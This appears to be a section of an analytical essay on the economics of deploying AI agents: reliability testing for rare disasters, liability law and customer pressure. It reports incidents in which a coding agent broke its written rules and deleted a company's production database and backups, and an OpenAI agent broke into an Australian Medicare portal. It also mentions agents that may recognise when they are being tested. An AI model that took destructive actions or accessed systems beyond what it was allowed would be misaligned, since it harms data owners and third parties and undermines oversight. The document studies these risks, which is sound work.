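GDPval's cost formula assigns the same cost to every failure, but Patwardhan and colleagues also had experts rate how bad GPT-5's failures were. The experts called about 3% of the failures catastrophic and about 29% either bad or catastrophic.

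The sample contained only work that had been judged worse than a human's version, so these are shares of failures, not of all tasks. If the rated failures were typical of the 61% of tasks that GPT-5 failed, up to 2 in 100 tasks would have had a catastrophic result before review, and up to 18 in 100 would have had a bad or catastrophic one.

About two catastrophic failures per hundred tasks can be enough to determine whether the model is worth using. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of these failures and each one they miss does $50,000 of harm. That adds about $90 to the average cost of a task, more than the $76 that GPT-5 saved in the earlier calculation with the same quality of review. Reviewers might catch more catastrophic failures than ordinary ones if disastrous mistakes are also obvious, but some are hard to spot, such as a plausible wrong figure in a financial model.

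GDPval also shows how a success rate can rise for reasons that have little to do with danger. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling the model to check its work and inspect the layout, the black squares disappeared and the win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also asked the model to check correctness, so some of the gain may have come from fewer serious mistakes, but the win rate alone cannot show how much.

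The ratings apply to a model from 2025, not to later ones. They also cover documents, and GDPval leaves out work that requires proprietary software or communication with other people. A bad result therefore does no harm until somebody relies on it, whereas an agent with access to a live system can do harm while it is still working.

### How much testing rare harm needs

A firm could try to measure the rate of disasters directly, by running an agent many times and counting them. The difficulty is the number of runs. Let p be the chance of a disaster on each task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a disaster is

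(1 − p)^n.

The firm wants to know how high p could be, given a clean record. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tasks without a disaster, the firm can be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below 1 in 100. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 tasks without a disaster. If one disaster occurs along the way, the upper limit on the rate after n tasks rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the firm needs about 47,000 tasks in total, with no second disaster.

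If an agent saves $20 per task but might delete $200,000 of data, it breaks even when it does so once in 10,000 tasks, because the deletions then cost an average of $20 per task. More generally, if the agent saves S per task and a disaster costs H, the highest acceptable disaster rate is S/H, and showing that the agent meets it takes 3H/S tasks without a disaster. With the same $20 saving and a $20 million disaster, that means three million tasks.

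If the firm used the agent for paid work, each task would save it S, so the 3H/S tasks needed as evidence would save it 3H, or three times the cost of one disaster. Few firms will run that many tasks purely as a test. Firms may be tempted to start using the agent and let the evidence build up, which would make the customers whose data is at risk part of the experiment.

The Princeton tests were not designed to find such rates. Five runs of 26 τ-bench tasks make 130 attempts, in which the destructive agent would have about a 6% chance of deleting anything. Even 130 independent attempts with no deletions would not rule out a rate as high as 2.3%. Repeated runs of one task are not really independent, so these attempts support a weaker conclusion than 130 different tasks would.

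The cost of testing depends heavily on whether a program can recognise the harm or an expert has to. Running 30,000 tests may be affordable if a program can check whether a database is intact, but not if an expert has to judge each result. GDPval's experts took more than an hour over each comparison, so 30,000 comparisons would occupy one person full-time for about 15 years.

The evidence also goes out of date when the model changes. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 the following April, 133 days later. A firm would have had to run about 225 tasks a day to reach 30,000 before the newer model arrived, and then start the count again. Some of the old evidence probably carries over between similar models, but nobody has a good way to tell how much. Princeton's tracker was one model behind at its last update because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.8 before the researchers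 could test it.

Conditions in deployment can also differ from those in testing, even when the model is the same. A test environment may lack the forgotten password or badly labelled folder that makes a disaster possible. Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents coped well with tool failures but did worse when the same request was reworded, and customers vary their wording all the time. An agent may also be able to tell that it is taking a known test, as with GAIA, where some file paths included the benchmark's name.

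Aviation has a far stricter limit. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing that aircraft meet this target through flying alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe by the 3/n rule, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Engineers instead have to work out how each part can fail, estimate the probabilities and add backups. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in a given hour is one in ten billion.

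Nobody can yet analyse the inside of a language model in this way, and a second copy of the same model is a poor safeguard because it is likely to make the same mistakes. The method does suit the ordinary software around an agent. If an agent has no permission to delete files, there is no need to run 30,000 trials to show that it rarely deletes them. If it can delete files, a backup it cannot access limits the damage.

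### Two incidents and who paid

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent, from Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It found an access token with broad permissions and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent could also reach PocketOS's backups.

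In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes how an agent deleted the company's production database and all the volume-level backups in nine seconds with a single call to Railway's systems. When asked why, the agent listed the safety rules it had violated. So PocketOS had written instructions against this kind of action, but they did not prevent it, and one action could delete both the database and its backups.

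PocketOS went through a 30-hour crisis, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. Its customers, car-rental businesses, had to reconstruct months of booking records by hand, though they had chosen neither the agent nor the access token. Railway worked to recover data and improve its safeguards. The whole episode is one failure in a count of completed tasks, the same as a script that doesn't run.

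The loss would have been worse if Railway had been unable to help. How severe a failure is can therefore depend on whether another company can repair it, and no test of the agent measures that.

Two months later, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says this happened during "internal training and evaluation", so no firm was saving wages by using the agent and the break-even rule does not apply directly. The incident is still an example of harm to people who had no dealings with the agent's operator.

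Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It then retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the server's program files and created a small test file.

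If OpenAI had scored the agent only on whether it found the spending figures, the breach could have counted as a success. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing what OpenAI called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Behaviour that occurs once in a hundred million runs will occur about ten times in every billion.

The direct harm seems to have been small. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent had accessed aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. Most of the cost came from finding out what had happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found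 it nearly 36 hours later. The agency's security team then spent days confirming the weakness and repairing the system, with analysts working overnight. The government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review. Taxpayers paid for this work, and would have had to pay for much of it even if the agent had taken nothing, because nobody could have known that without checking.

OpenAI paid for its own review and received a good deal of bad publicity. It apologised and promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response taskforce, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports. It made that commitment after the breach became public, as scrutiny was growing. By November, the government was planning a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown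 after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Such penalties would give a developer a financial reason to prevent another breach, even one that does little direct harm.

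## How much of the harm the law charges back to the firm

Fines like those Australia is planning are one way to make a firm pay for harm to others. Lawsuits by the people harmed are an older way. In the refund example, an average error does $2,000 of harm, of which the retailer expects to pay only $50. The more of that $2,000 victims recover from the retailer, the smaller the gap between break-even and safe reliability.

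### Negligence and strict liability

Courts have two main rules for deciding when someone who causes harm must pay for it. Under strict liability, the person pays however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took less care than the court thinks they should have. According to Shavell's survey of accident law, negligence is the usual rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

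Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident does. The total cost to society is

x + p(x)h,

and the best level of care, x*, makes this total as small as possible. Under strict liability, the firm bears both terms and so chooses x*. Under negligence, it also chooses x* if the court sets the standard there. A firm that spends x* owes nothing more. A firm that spends less bears x + p(x)h, which is at least x* + p(x*)h and therefore more than x* alone.

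A court needs more information to apply negligence than strict liability, which only requires it to measure the harm. Under negligence, the court must also work out how much care would have been best and how much the firm took, and some kinds of care are nearly impossible to observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. In the retailer's case, it might be how closely staff read the agent's decisions before approving them, since a court can easily confirm that someone clicked "approve" but not that they were paying attention.

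Courts also tend to consider how carefully a firm did something, and seldom whether it should have done so much of it. If the retailer tests and monitors its agent properly and a court finds that it was not negligent, the retailer owes nothing for the $2,000 harms. Its cost per error falls to the $50 of rework, and its break-even reliability falls to 59%. If the court instead treated the use of any agent below 98.02% reliability as negligent, the retailer would have to pay for all the harm such an agent did and would not use one. Negligence liability can therefore lead firms to safe reliability, but only if courts make reliability part of the standard of care and know what figure to require.

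### From $2,000 to $50

The retailer's $50 assumes that one harm in twenty leads to a paid claim and that the claim recovers half the loss. One-twentieth of $1,000 is $50, or 2.5% of the harm. If k is the share of the harm that the retailer expects to pay and W is the cost of rework, break-even reliability is

r_H − S/(W + kh).

The table shows how it changes with k.

| Share of harm the retailer expects to pay | Cost per error, F | Break-even reliability | Gap (points) |
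|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 | 59.00% | 39.02 |
| 2.5% | $100 | 79.00% | 19.02 |
| 10% | $250 | 91.00% | 7.02 |
| 25% | $550 | 95.36% | 2.66 |
| 50% | $1,050 | 97.10% | 0.93 |
| 100% | $2,050 | 98.02% | 0 |

If half of all harms led to full payment, break-even reliability would be about 97.1%, less than a point below safe reliability. Raising that share from 2.5% to 10% closes twelve points of the gap, while raising it from 50% to 100% closes less than one. The remaining gap is still expensive, because an agent with 97.1% reliability costs society about $19 per request after counting the saving, compared with $390 for an agent with 79%.

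A rate of one paid claim in twenty harms doesn't require an extreme failure at any single stage. Suppose half the victims realise that the retailer has wronged them, a fifth of those make a claim, and half of the claims succeed. Multiplying the three fractions gives one in twenty. Fixing one stage therefore has a limited effect. If every victim realised they had been wronged, the retailer's expected liability would only double, and break-even reliability would still be about 86%.

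### Harms that never become paid claims

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, list reasons why someone who causes harm may never face a successful claim. The victim may be unable to identify them or to prove that they caused the harm, especially if it appears years later. The deadline for suing may have passed, or the case may cost more to bring than it is worth.

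A job applicant may never learn that an AI system rejected them, and few customers would hire a lawyer over an $80 refund. Winning a case doesn't guarantee full compensation either. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan cite research showing that most people with non-fatal injuries do not get back everything they lost.

Proving causation can be hard even when the firm was careless. In a negligence case, the victim usually has to show that the harm would probably not have happened if the firm had taken proper care. Suppose the retailer carelessly skips review, and a proper review would have caught 42% of the agent's errors, as it did for one employee in the example from Huang and colleagues. For any one victim, review probably would not have prevented the harm. If the court has no better evidence about individual cases, every victim loses, and the retailer pays nothing for the 42% of harm it could have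 prevented. If review would have caught 60% of errors, every victim could win, and the retailer would pay even for the 40% review would have missed.

Contracts can stop claims too. A company's terms of service may disclaim responsibility for what its AI system tells customers, or require each customer to arbitrate individually. If a thousand customers each lose $80, no single claim is worth bringing, even though the losses total $80,000.

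### Can a firm disown what its AI system says?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, an early case decided in 2024 by a British Columbia tribunal, a passenger had relied on the airline's chatbot for information about a discount that the airline then refused. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). The tribunal rejected this and held the airline as responsible for its chatbot as for the rest of its website. The passenger won only a few hundred dollars, and could pursue so small a sum because the tribunal handles minor claims cheaply. Its decisions do not bind other courts.

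A German ruling goes further, because the victims were not customers of the company that ran the AI system. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable after its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, falsely linked two publishers to subscription traps and other dubious practices. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law normally makes a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. But the court found that an AI Overview composes new statements, some of which appear in none of the sources, rather than just listing what others have written.

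If a company is liable only after a warning, it pays nothing for the harm done before the warning arrives. If its system produces a different falsehood each time, it may never repeat the one the company was warned about, and the company may never pay. Victims may also have nobody else to sue, because no human wrote the false statement. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court's written reasons include the concern that victims would otherwise have no legal remedy.

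*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the judges rejected Google's defence that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. They issued an interim injunction ordering Google to stop spreading the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and made it bear 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal. The injunction makes repeating the claims expensive, but it does not compensate the publishers for the harm already done.

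Vetrugno sees the same trend in other German rulings. A Hamburg court applied personality rights, which protect a person's reputation, to a chatbot's fabrication, and courts in Frankfurt and Hamm relied on competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, whose decision will carry more weight than any of these.

Schneier estimates that Google could be producing 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. The estimate assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true figure is lower. Most of the errors are harmless, but Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. Schneier thinks the German ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews if it stands, and would welcome the ruling if it forced Google to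 make such errors exceedingly rare. He adds that liability could make many current uses of agents unprofitable.

### Developer or deployer

When a retailer's agent harms a customer, the retailer may blame the company that built the model, and that company may blame the way the retailer set up the agent. Often both are partly right. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, gives the example of an agent that leaks private information while handling a complaint. An employee wanted only a draft reply. The leak could happen only because the employee's company had connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer had set it to send messages without asking.

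Courts can hold more than one company responsible. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that a US court let discrimination claims against Workday proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as the employers' agent. Workday could therefore be directly liable alongside the employers. Developers and deployers can agree by contract who will pay, but these contracts do not bind consumers or regulators.

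Even if victims always recovered everything, how the law split the damages between the companies would affect how careful each one is. Suppose the retailer and the developer each had to pay half of the $2,000. An error would then cost the retailer $1,050 directly, including rework. The developer could add its own expected payments to the price of the agent. If it could see how reliable the agent was at each retailer and set each price to match, each retailer would again face the full cost of its errors. But a developer with thousands of customers may charge them all the same price. A careless retailer then pays only half of the extra harm it causes, and the developer's other customers share the rest.

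Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm on its own. A victim must still prove the rest of the case, including causation.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, takes a similar view of agents. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he compared an agent to a tool carrying out someone's instructions and objected to language that treats it as a person. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson wants to use existing laws before considering new ones. Within days of the event, news reports confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, partly over agents that had operated outside their test environments.

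Ferguson's remarks are not law, as Brinsa points out, and they do not mean that developers are liable for everything their models do. As a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson opposed a case against Rytr, an AI writing service that customers could use to generate fake reviews. He thought a company that sells a product with both lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to break the law. He has also said that when companies claimed an AI system had escaped human control, the records showed it doing what it had been told. In the PocketOS case, however, the agent broke its written rules, although it used only the access it had been given.

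The FTC also has limited power to recover money for victims. Recoveries have fallen significantly since a Supreme Court decision took away one of its main ways of getting money back, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing*. Senator Maria Cantwell has reintroduced a bill to restore that power. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, Senator Mark Warner has proposed creating a federal registry of trusted agents and requiring agents to operate like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. Neither proposal would by itself make a firm pay for all the harm its agents do.

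Laws against hacking may have another weakness. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, who agrees that agents do not act independently of their creators. But the main federal hacking statute applies to people who access a computer intentionally. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, it may be hard to find a person who had the required intent.

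### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, software, including AI systems, counts as a product, and its manufacturer is strictly liable for harm caused by a defect. The victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

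Several provisions address the obstacles victims face. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the victim has a plausible case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely, and the company then has to rebut it. A manufacturer cannot escape this liability through its terms of service. A company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer.

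However, the directive changes almost nothing for the retailer in the refund example. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as a wrongly refused refund. The car-rental businesses that lost their booking records in the PocketOS incident would also get nothing, because the directive compensates only individuals. And a retailer that uses someone else's agent is not usually the agent's manufacturer. The directive could raise a developer's expected liability for a medical or driving system without changing the liability of many deployers.

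EU members must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The European Commission proposed a companion law that would have made negligence easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. Negligence claims against deployers therefore still depend mainly on each country's rules.

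### When the firm cannot pay

A victim can find the right company, prove the case and still go unpaid because the company doesn't have the money. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, works out how this affects its behaviour. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, as before. But a company can't lose more than its assets, y, so if y is less than h it will minimise

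x + p(x)y.

A company with $30,000 treats an accident that makes it liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes it liable for $30,000. It may take too little care and take up an activity it would avoid if it had to pay in full. It also has less reason to insure, since 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses it would never bear.

Suppose this company could spend $1,400 on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a $100,000 accident from 5% to 1%. The safeguard prevents $4,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. Under strict liability, however, it saves the company only 4% of $30,000, or $1,200, so the company doesn't buy it.

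Negligence gives the company a stronger incentive than strict liability does, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If a court would consider the safeguard part of proper care, going without it costs the company 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, in expected liability, so buying it for $1,400 is cheaper. Shavell concludes that a lack of assets weakens the incentive to take care less under negligence than under strict liability. But if the company had less than $28,000, it would skip the safeguard under either rule.

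Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan object that this version of negligence leaves out causation. A careless company can escape liability for accidents that would have happened even if it had been careful. In the example, the chance of an accident is 1% even with the safeguard, so a company that skips it is liable only for the additional 4% risk. Its expected liability drops back to $1,200, and it skips the safeguard just as it would under strict liability. They find more generally that when companies lack assets, negligence with this causation test can do better than strict liability, equally well, or worse, depending on the kind of accident and precaution.

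Limited assets matter most for rare, expensive failures. The destructive agent in the earlier example saved $20 per task and destroyed $200,000 of data about once in 2,000 tasks. Even if every victim sued and won, a firm with $30,000 in assets would expect to pay only $15 per task. It would gain nearly $5 per task, while society as a whole would lose about $80. The firm would save $40,000, on average, before the first deletion, but if its owners withdrew that money as it came in, the victim could still collect only $30,000.

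### Why missing lawsuits and missing assets differ

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that a firm's behaviour can be affected differently when victims don't sue than when the firm lacks the assets to pay. Economists had often treated these as the same problem because both reduce what the firm expects to pay. If only one victim in twenty sues, the firm's expected payment falls to a twentieth of the harm, however large the harm is. A lack of assets caps the payment, so it makes no difference when the harm is below the cap.

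The difference shows up when a precaution makes accidents less severe but not less frequent. Suppose a backup would reduce the harm from a deletion from $200,000 to $50,000. A rich firm that pays one victim in twenty would save $7,500 per deletion on average, so it has some reason to buy the backup. A firm that has only $30,000 and is sued by every victim would lose all of it either way, so it has no financial reason to buy the backup. It would still gain from testing that made deletions less frequent.

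A lack of assets can lead a firm to spend too much on safety, because victims can't claim money the firm has already spent on precautions. If the chance of an accident is p, each dollar spent on care costs the firm only 1 − p dollars, since it would have lost that dollar anyway in an accident. This effect is small when accidents are rare, as most AI disasters would have to be for the firm to stay in business. When the effect is large, it can partly offset the effect of lawsuits that are never brought, so the two problems together may do less damage than one alone.

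### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to AI characters, illustrates how people can bring legal claims against a firm with limited assets. In September 2025, the families of minors filed three lawsuits against its owner, Character Technologies, two in Colorado and one in New York. Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that the families blamed the company and Google, which has ties to it, for harms including a suicide and a suicide attempt. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* named the company and its two founders as defendants.

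Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell all or nearly all of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. The bankruptcy is therefore not evidence that liability ruined the company, and it does not show whether the claims against it were sound.

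Disney's opening bid was $20 million. In early December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reported a winning bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. If $32 million were all the money available, the debts came to exactly $50 million and all creditors ranked equally, each would get at most 64 cents on the dollar. Lawyers' fees and payments to secured creditors would leave less for everyone else, including anyone with an unpaid injury claim.

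The company says the service will keep running under its new owner. In sales of this kind, the buyer usually takes the assets free of most claims against the seller. An AI service can therefore keep running after the company that was liable for its past harms no longer exists. This gives people with claims a reason to also sue founders and business partners, who may have assets of their own, but the claimants then have to prove that those defendants were legally responsible too.

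### Multiplying damages

If only some harms lead to a payment, courts could in principle make up the difference by charging more for those that do. Let q be the chance that the firm pays for a given harm. Setting damages at

h/q

makes its expected payment q × h/q, which equals h. With one harm in twenty leading to a paid claim, a customer who lost $2,000 would be awarded $40,000. The retailer would expect to pay $2,000 per error, and its break-even reliability would rise to the safe level of 98.02%.

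Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan describe punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, as the typical solution to missing lawsuits. But courts generally reserve them for malicious or reckless behaviour, whereas the formula applies to every harm that might escape a claim, including honest mistakes. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the refund case would need an award of nineteen times the compensation. German courts do not award punitive damages.

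Courts would also struggle to find the right multiplier, because they see only the harms that lead to claims and have to guess at the rest. The chance of paying differs between kinds of error, since a passenger with a cancelled flight notices at once, while a rejected job applicant may never learn of the error. And a $40,000 award would encourage more people to sue. If the chance of payment rose to one in ten while the multiplier stayed at twenty, the retailer would expect to pay $4,000 for each $2,000 harm. Its break-even reliability would be 98.51%, above the safe level, and it would reject some agents that were worth using.

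Multiplying damages may have no effect on a firm with few assets. If one claim in twenty succeeds, the multiplier would be twenty, and damages for a $200,000 deletion would be $4 million. A firm with $30,000 would lose $30,000 whether the court ordered it to pay $200,000 or $4 million.

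## When customers close the gap, and when firms are more cautious than safety requires

Customers, like courts, can put pressure on a firm. If a retailer's agent rejects a valid refund claim, the customer may shop elsewhere and tell friends to do the same. If that would cost the retailer enough, it will wait until the agent is safe before deploying it, even without a lawsuit, fine or regulation.

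The refund example has so far assumed no lost custom, which left F at $100. Let B be the profit the retailer loses, on average, because customers leave after an error. Break-even reliability is then

r_H − S/(100 + B).

D doesn't include lost business, because a customer who leaves usually buys from a rival, which gains roughly what the retailer loses. Safe reliability therefore stays at 98.02%.

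| Lost custom per error, B | Cost per error, F | Break-even reliability | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | 79.00% | 19.02 |
| $100 | $200 | 89.00% | 9.02 |
| $400 | $500 | 95.00% | 3.02 |
| $900 | $1,000 | 97.00% | 1.02 |
| $1,950 | $2,050 | 98.02% | 0 |
| $3,000 | $3,100 | 98.35% | −0.33 |

Customers close the gap completely when an average error costs the retailer $1,950 in lost custom. If a typical customer is worth $300 in future profit, each error would have to drive away six or seven customers. Only one of them is the victim, so the others would have to leave because they heard about the error. If half the victims noticed the mistake and only they left, the average loss of custom per error, B, would be $150 and break-even would be 91%. That removes almost two-thirds of the gap, but an agent with 91% reliability still makes nine times as many errors as the staff.

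### The case for relying on customers

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that lawsuits often add little to the pressure from customers and regulators. They examine product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm to their own customers.

The argument starts with fully informed buyers. If a $25 guard on a chainsaw prevents $100 of accident losses, buyers who know this will pay $25 more for a saw that has one. The manufacturer will then fit the guard because it sells, even if no court or regulator is involved.

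Real buyers know less, but they can react strongly to bad news. In 1982, after seven people died from contaminated Tylenol capsules, Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5%. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996, when bacteria in some products killed one person and made sixty ill. Polinsky and Shavell expect this pressure to be strongest for widely sold products, because journalists and regulators watch them closely and their makers have more sales to lose. They expect it to be weaker when harm is small, rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to a product.

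They then look for evidence that liability made products safer during the 1970s and 1980s, when lawsuits multiplied. Studies of three industries found no measurable effect:

- **Small aircraft.** Manufacturers' spending on liability claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling for years, and it fell more slowly after liability expanded.
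- **Cars.** John Graham's statistical analysis of 1950 to 1988 found no detectable reduction in deaths. He also studied five specific problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. He concluded that other pressures would eventually have produced every improvement, though lawsuits may have hastened some of them.
- **Childhood vaccines.** Lawsuits against makers of the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87. The vaccine stayed essentially the same.

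Lawsuits are expensive. A national survey found that victims receive about 46 cents of every dollar that defendants pay, and other studies give similar figures. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that getting a dollar to a victim takes about a dollar in legal and administrative expenses. In the refund example, suppose every error led to a fully paid $2,000 claim and another $2,000 in legal costs. At 98.02% reliability, the legal costs alone would average about $40 per request, twice what the agent saves.

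Liability has another possible benefit, which is that it raises the price of a risky product and so discourages buyers who underestimate the risk. Polinsky and Shavell work out when this is worth the legal costs. Let H be the expected harm per unit and λ the fraction by which buyers underestimate it. Without liability, buyers act as if the product were λH cheaper than it really is. With liability, they no longer ignore the harm, but legal costs make the product seem (2 − λ)H/3 dearer than it should be. With a straight-line demand curve, the loss to society grows with the square of either pricing mistake, so liability does better only if

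λ > (2 − λ)/3,

which means λ > 1/2. Buyers would have to miss more than half the risk, and Polinsky and Shavell doubt that they generally do so for widely sold products.

### The reply from Goldberg and Zipursky

Law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) call this evidence "surprisingly scant" in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They object that Polinsky and Shavell would cut back a body of law because social scientists have not measured its benefits, a test that few laws would pass. They also think Polinsky and Shavell put too much trust in markets and in regulators with well-known failings. The argument also leaves out a principle Goldberg and Zipursky consider basic, that someone wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker to account.

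They also object that the studies look at aircraft and vaccines, unusual products whose makers have limited room to make them safer. The studies also cover a period when courts moved from negligence to a stricter rule based on product defects, so the findings may show only that the stricter rule added little to negligence.

Polinsky and Shavell reply in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010) that they never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They point out that manufacturers can make aircraft sturdier and vaccines purer, and that their critics cite no study finding that liability reduced accidents. Goldberg and Zipursky call the case for product liability easy and concede that it is expensive, but they don't weigh that expense against its benefits, which is a serious omission.

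On the change of legal rule, however, Goldberg and Zipursky have the better argument. Polinsky and Shavell reply that if negligence had made firms safer, a stricter rule should have made them safer still. But in Shavell's own model of accidents, described earlier, both rules lead a firm to take the same care if courts set the negligence standard correctly, so switching between them would leave the accident rate unchanged even if each rule prevented many accidents. Their reply works only if courts applying negligence had overlooked important precautions. Their studies are therefore poor evidence about a firm that expects to pay almost nothing, like the retailer that pays 2.5% of the harm.

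The studies also come from heavily regulated industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration must certify an aircraft's design, for example, whereas no agency certifies an AI refund agent before a retailer switches it on. Even if Polinsky and Shavell are right that lawsuits add little to regulation and customer pressure, customer pressure alone may not be enough.

### Who is harmed, and what buyers can see

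Customers can close the gap without help only if they are the people harmed, they see the risk, and they can switch to something safer.

A coding agent that deletes its buyer's own data meets the first condition. The agent in the earlier example saved $20 per task, but its deletions cost an average of $100 per task. A company that owns the data bears the whole loss, so its F equals D. If the company knew the risk, it would refuse the agent or block its access to the data. It would do so even if it thought the risk was a quarter of its true size, because it would still expect to lose $25 to save $20. It can probably switch, because several developers sell coding agents.

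The hardest part for the company is seeing the risk. Even after a thousand tasks, it would probably have lost nothing, and its records would then understate the average cost of a failure by more than 99%, far beyond the 50% at which Polinsky and Shavell's calculation begins to favour liability. Publicity can help, as when the founder of PocketOS published an account of how an agent had deleted his company's database. His account warned other companies about a danger they might not see in their own records for years.

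The car-rental businesses that used PocketOS were in a weaker position. They could leave PocketOS, but before the deletion they had little way of knowing which coding agent it used or what that agent could access.

Customer pressure largely disappears when the person harmed is not a customer. Suppose a research firm's agent breaks into a government health website to find figures for a client, much as OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. The client receives the figures and may never learn how the agent got them. The people who have to investigate and repair the website are not the firm's customers, so they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

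Polinsky and Shavell also distinguish harm to customers from harm to strangers. A pizza parlour loses business if its pizzas poison people, but probably not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. They note that Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. This is weak evidence about how drivers reacted, because oil prices also affect revenue, but it is consistent with the argument. They conclude that the case for liability is stronger when firms harm strangers. In the refund figures, harm to strangers would leave lost custom at zero and break-even at 79%.

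### When the agent costs more than the human

Everything so far has assumed that the agent is cheaper than the human. Now suppose the retailer's agent costs $35 per request, $5 more than the human, perhaps because a second system checks every decision. S is −$5. With F back at $100, break-even reliability is

0.99 + 5/100 = 1.04, or 104%.

No system can reach 104%, so the retailer never deploys the agent. Human errors cost the retailer only $1 per request on average, and even a perfect agent could save no more than that dollar. Safe reliability is

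0.99 + 5/2,050, or about 99.24%.

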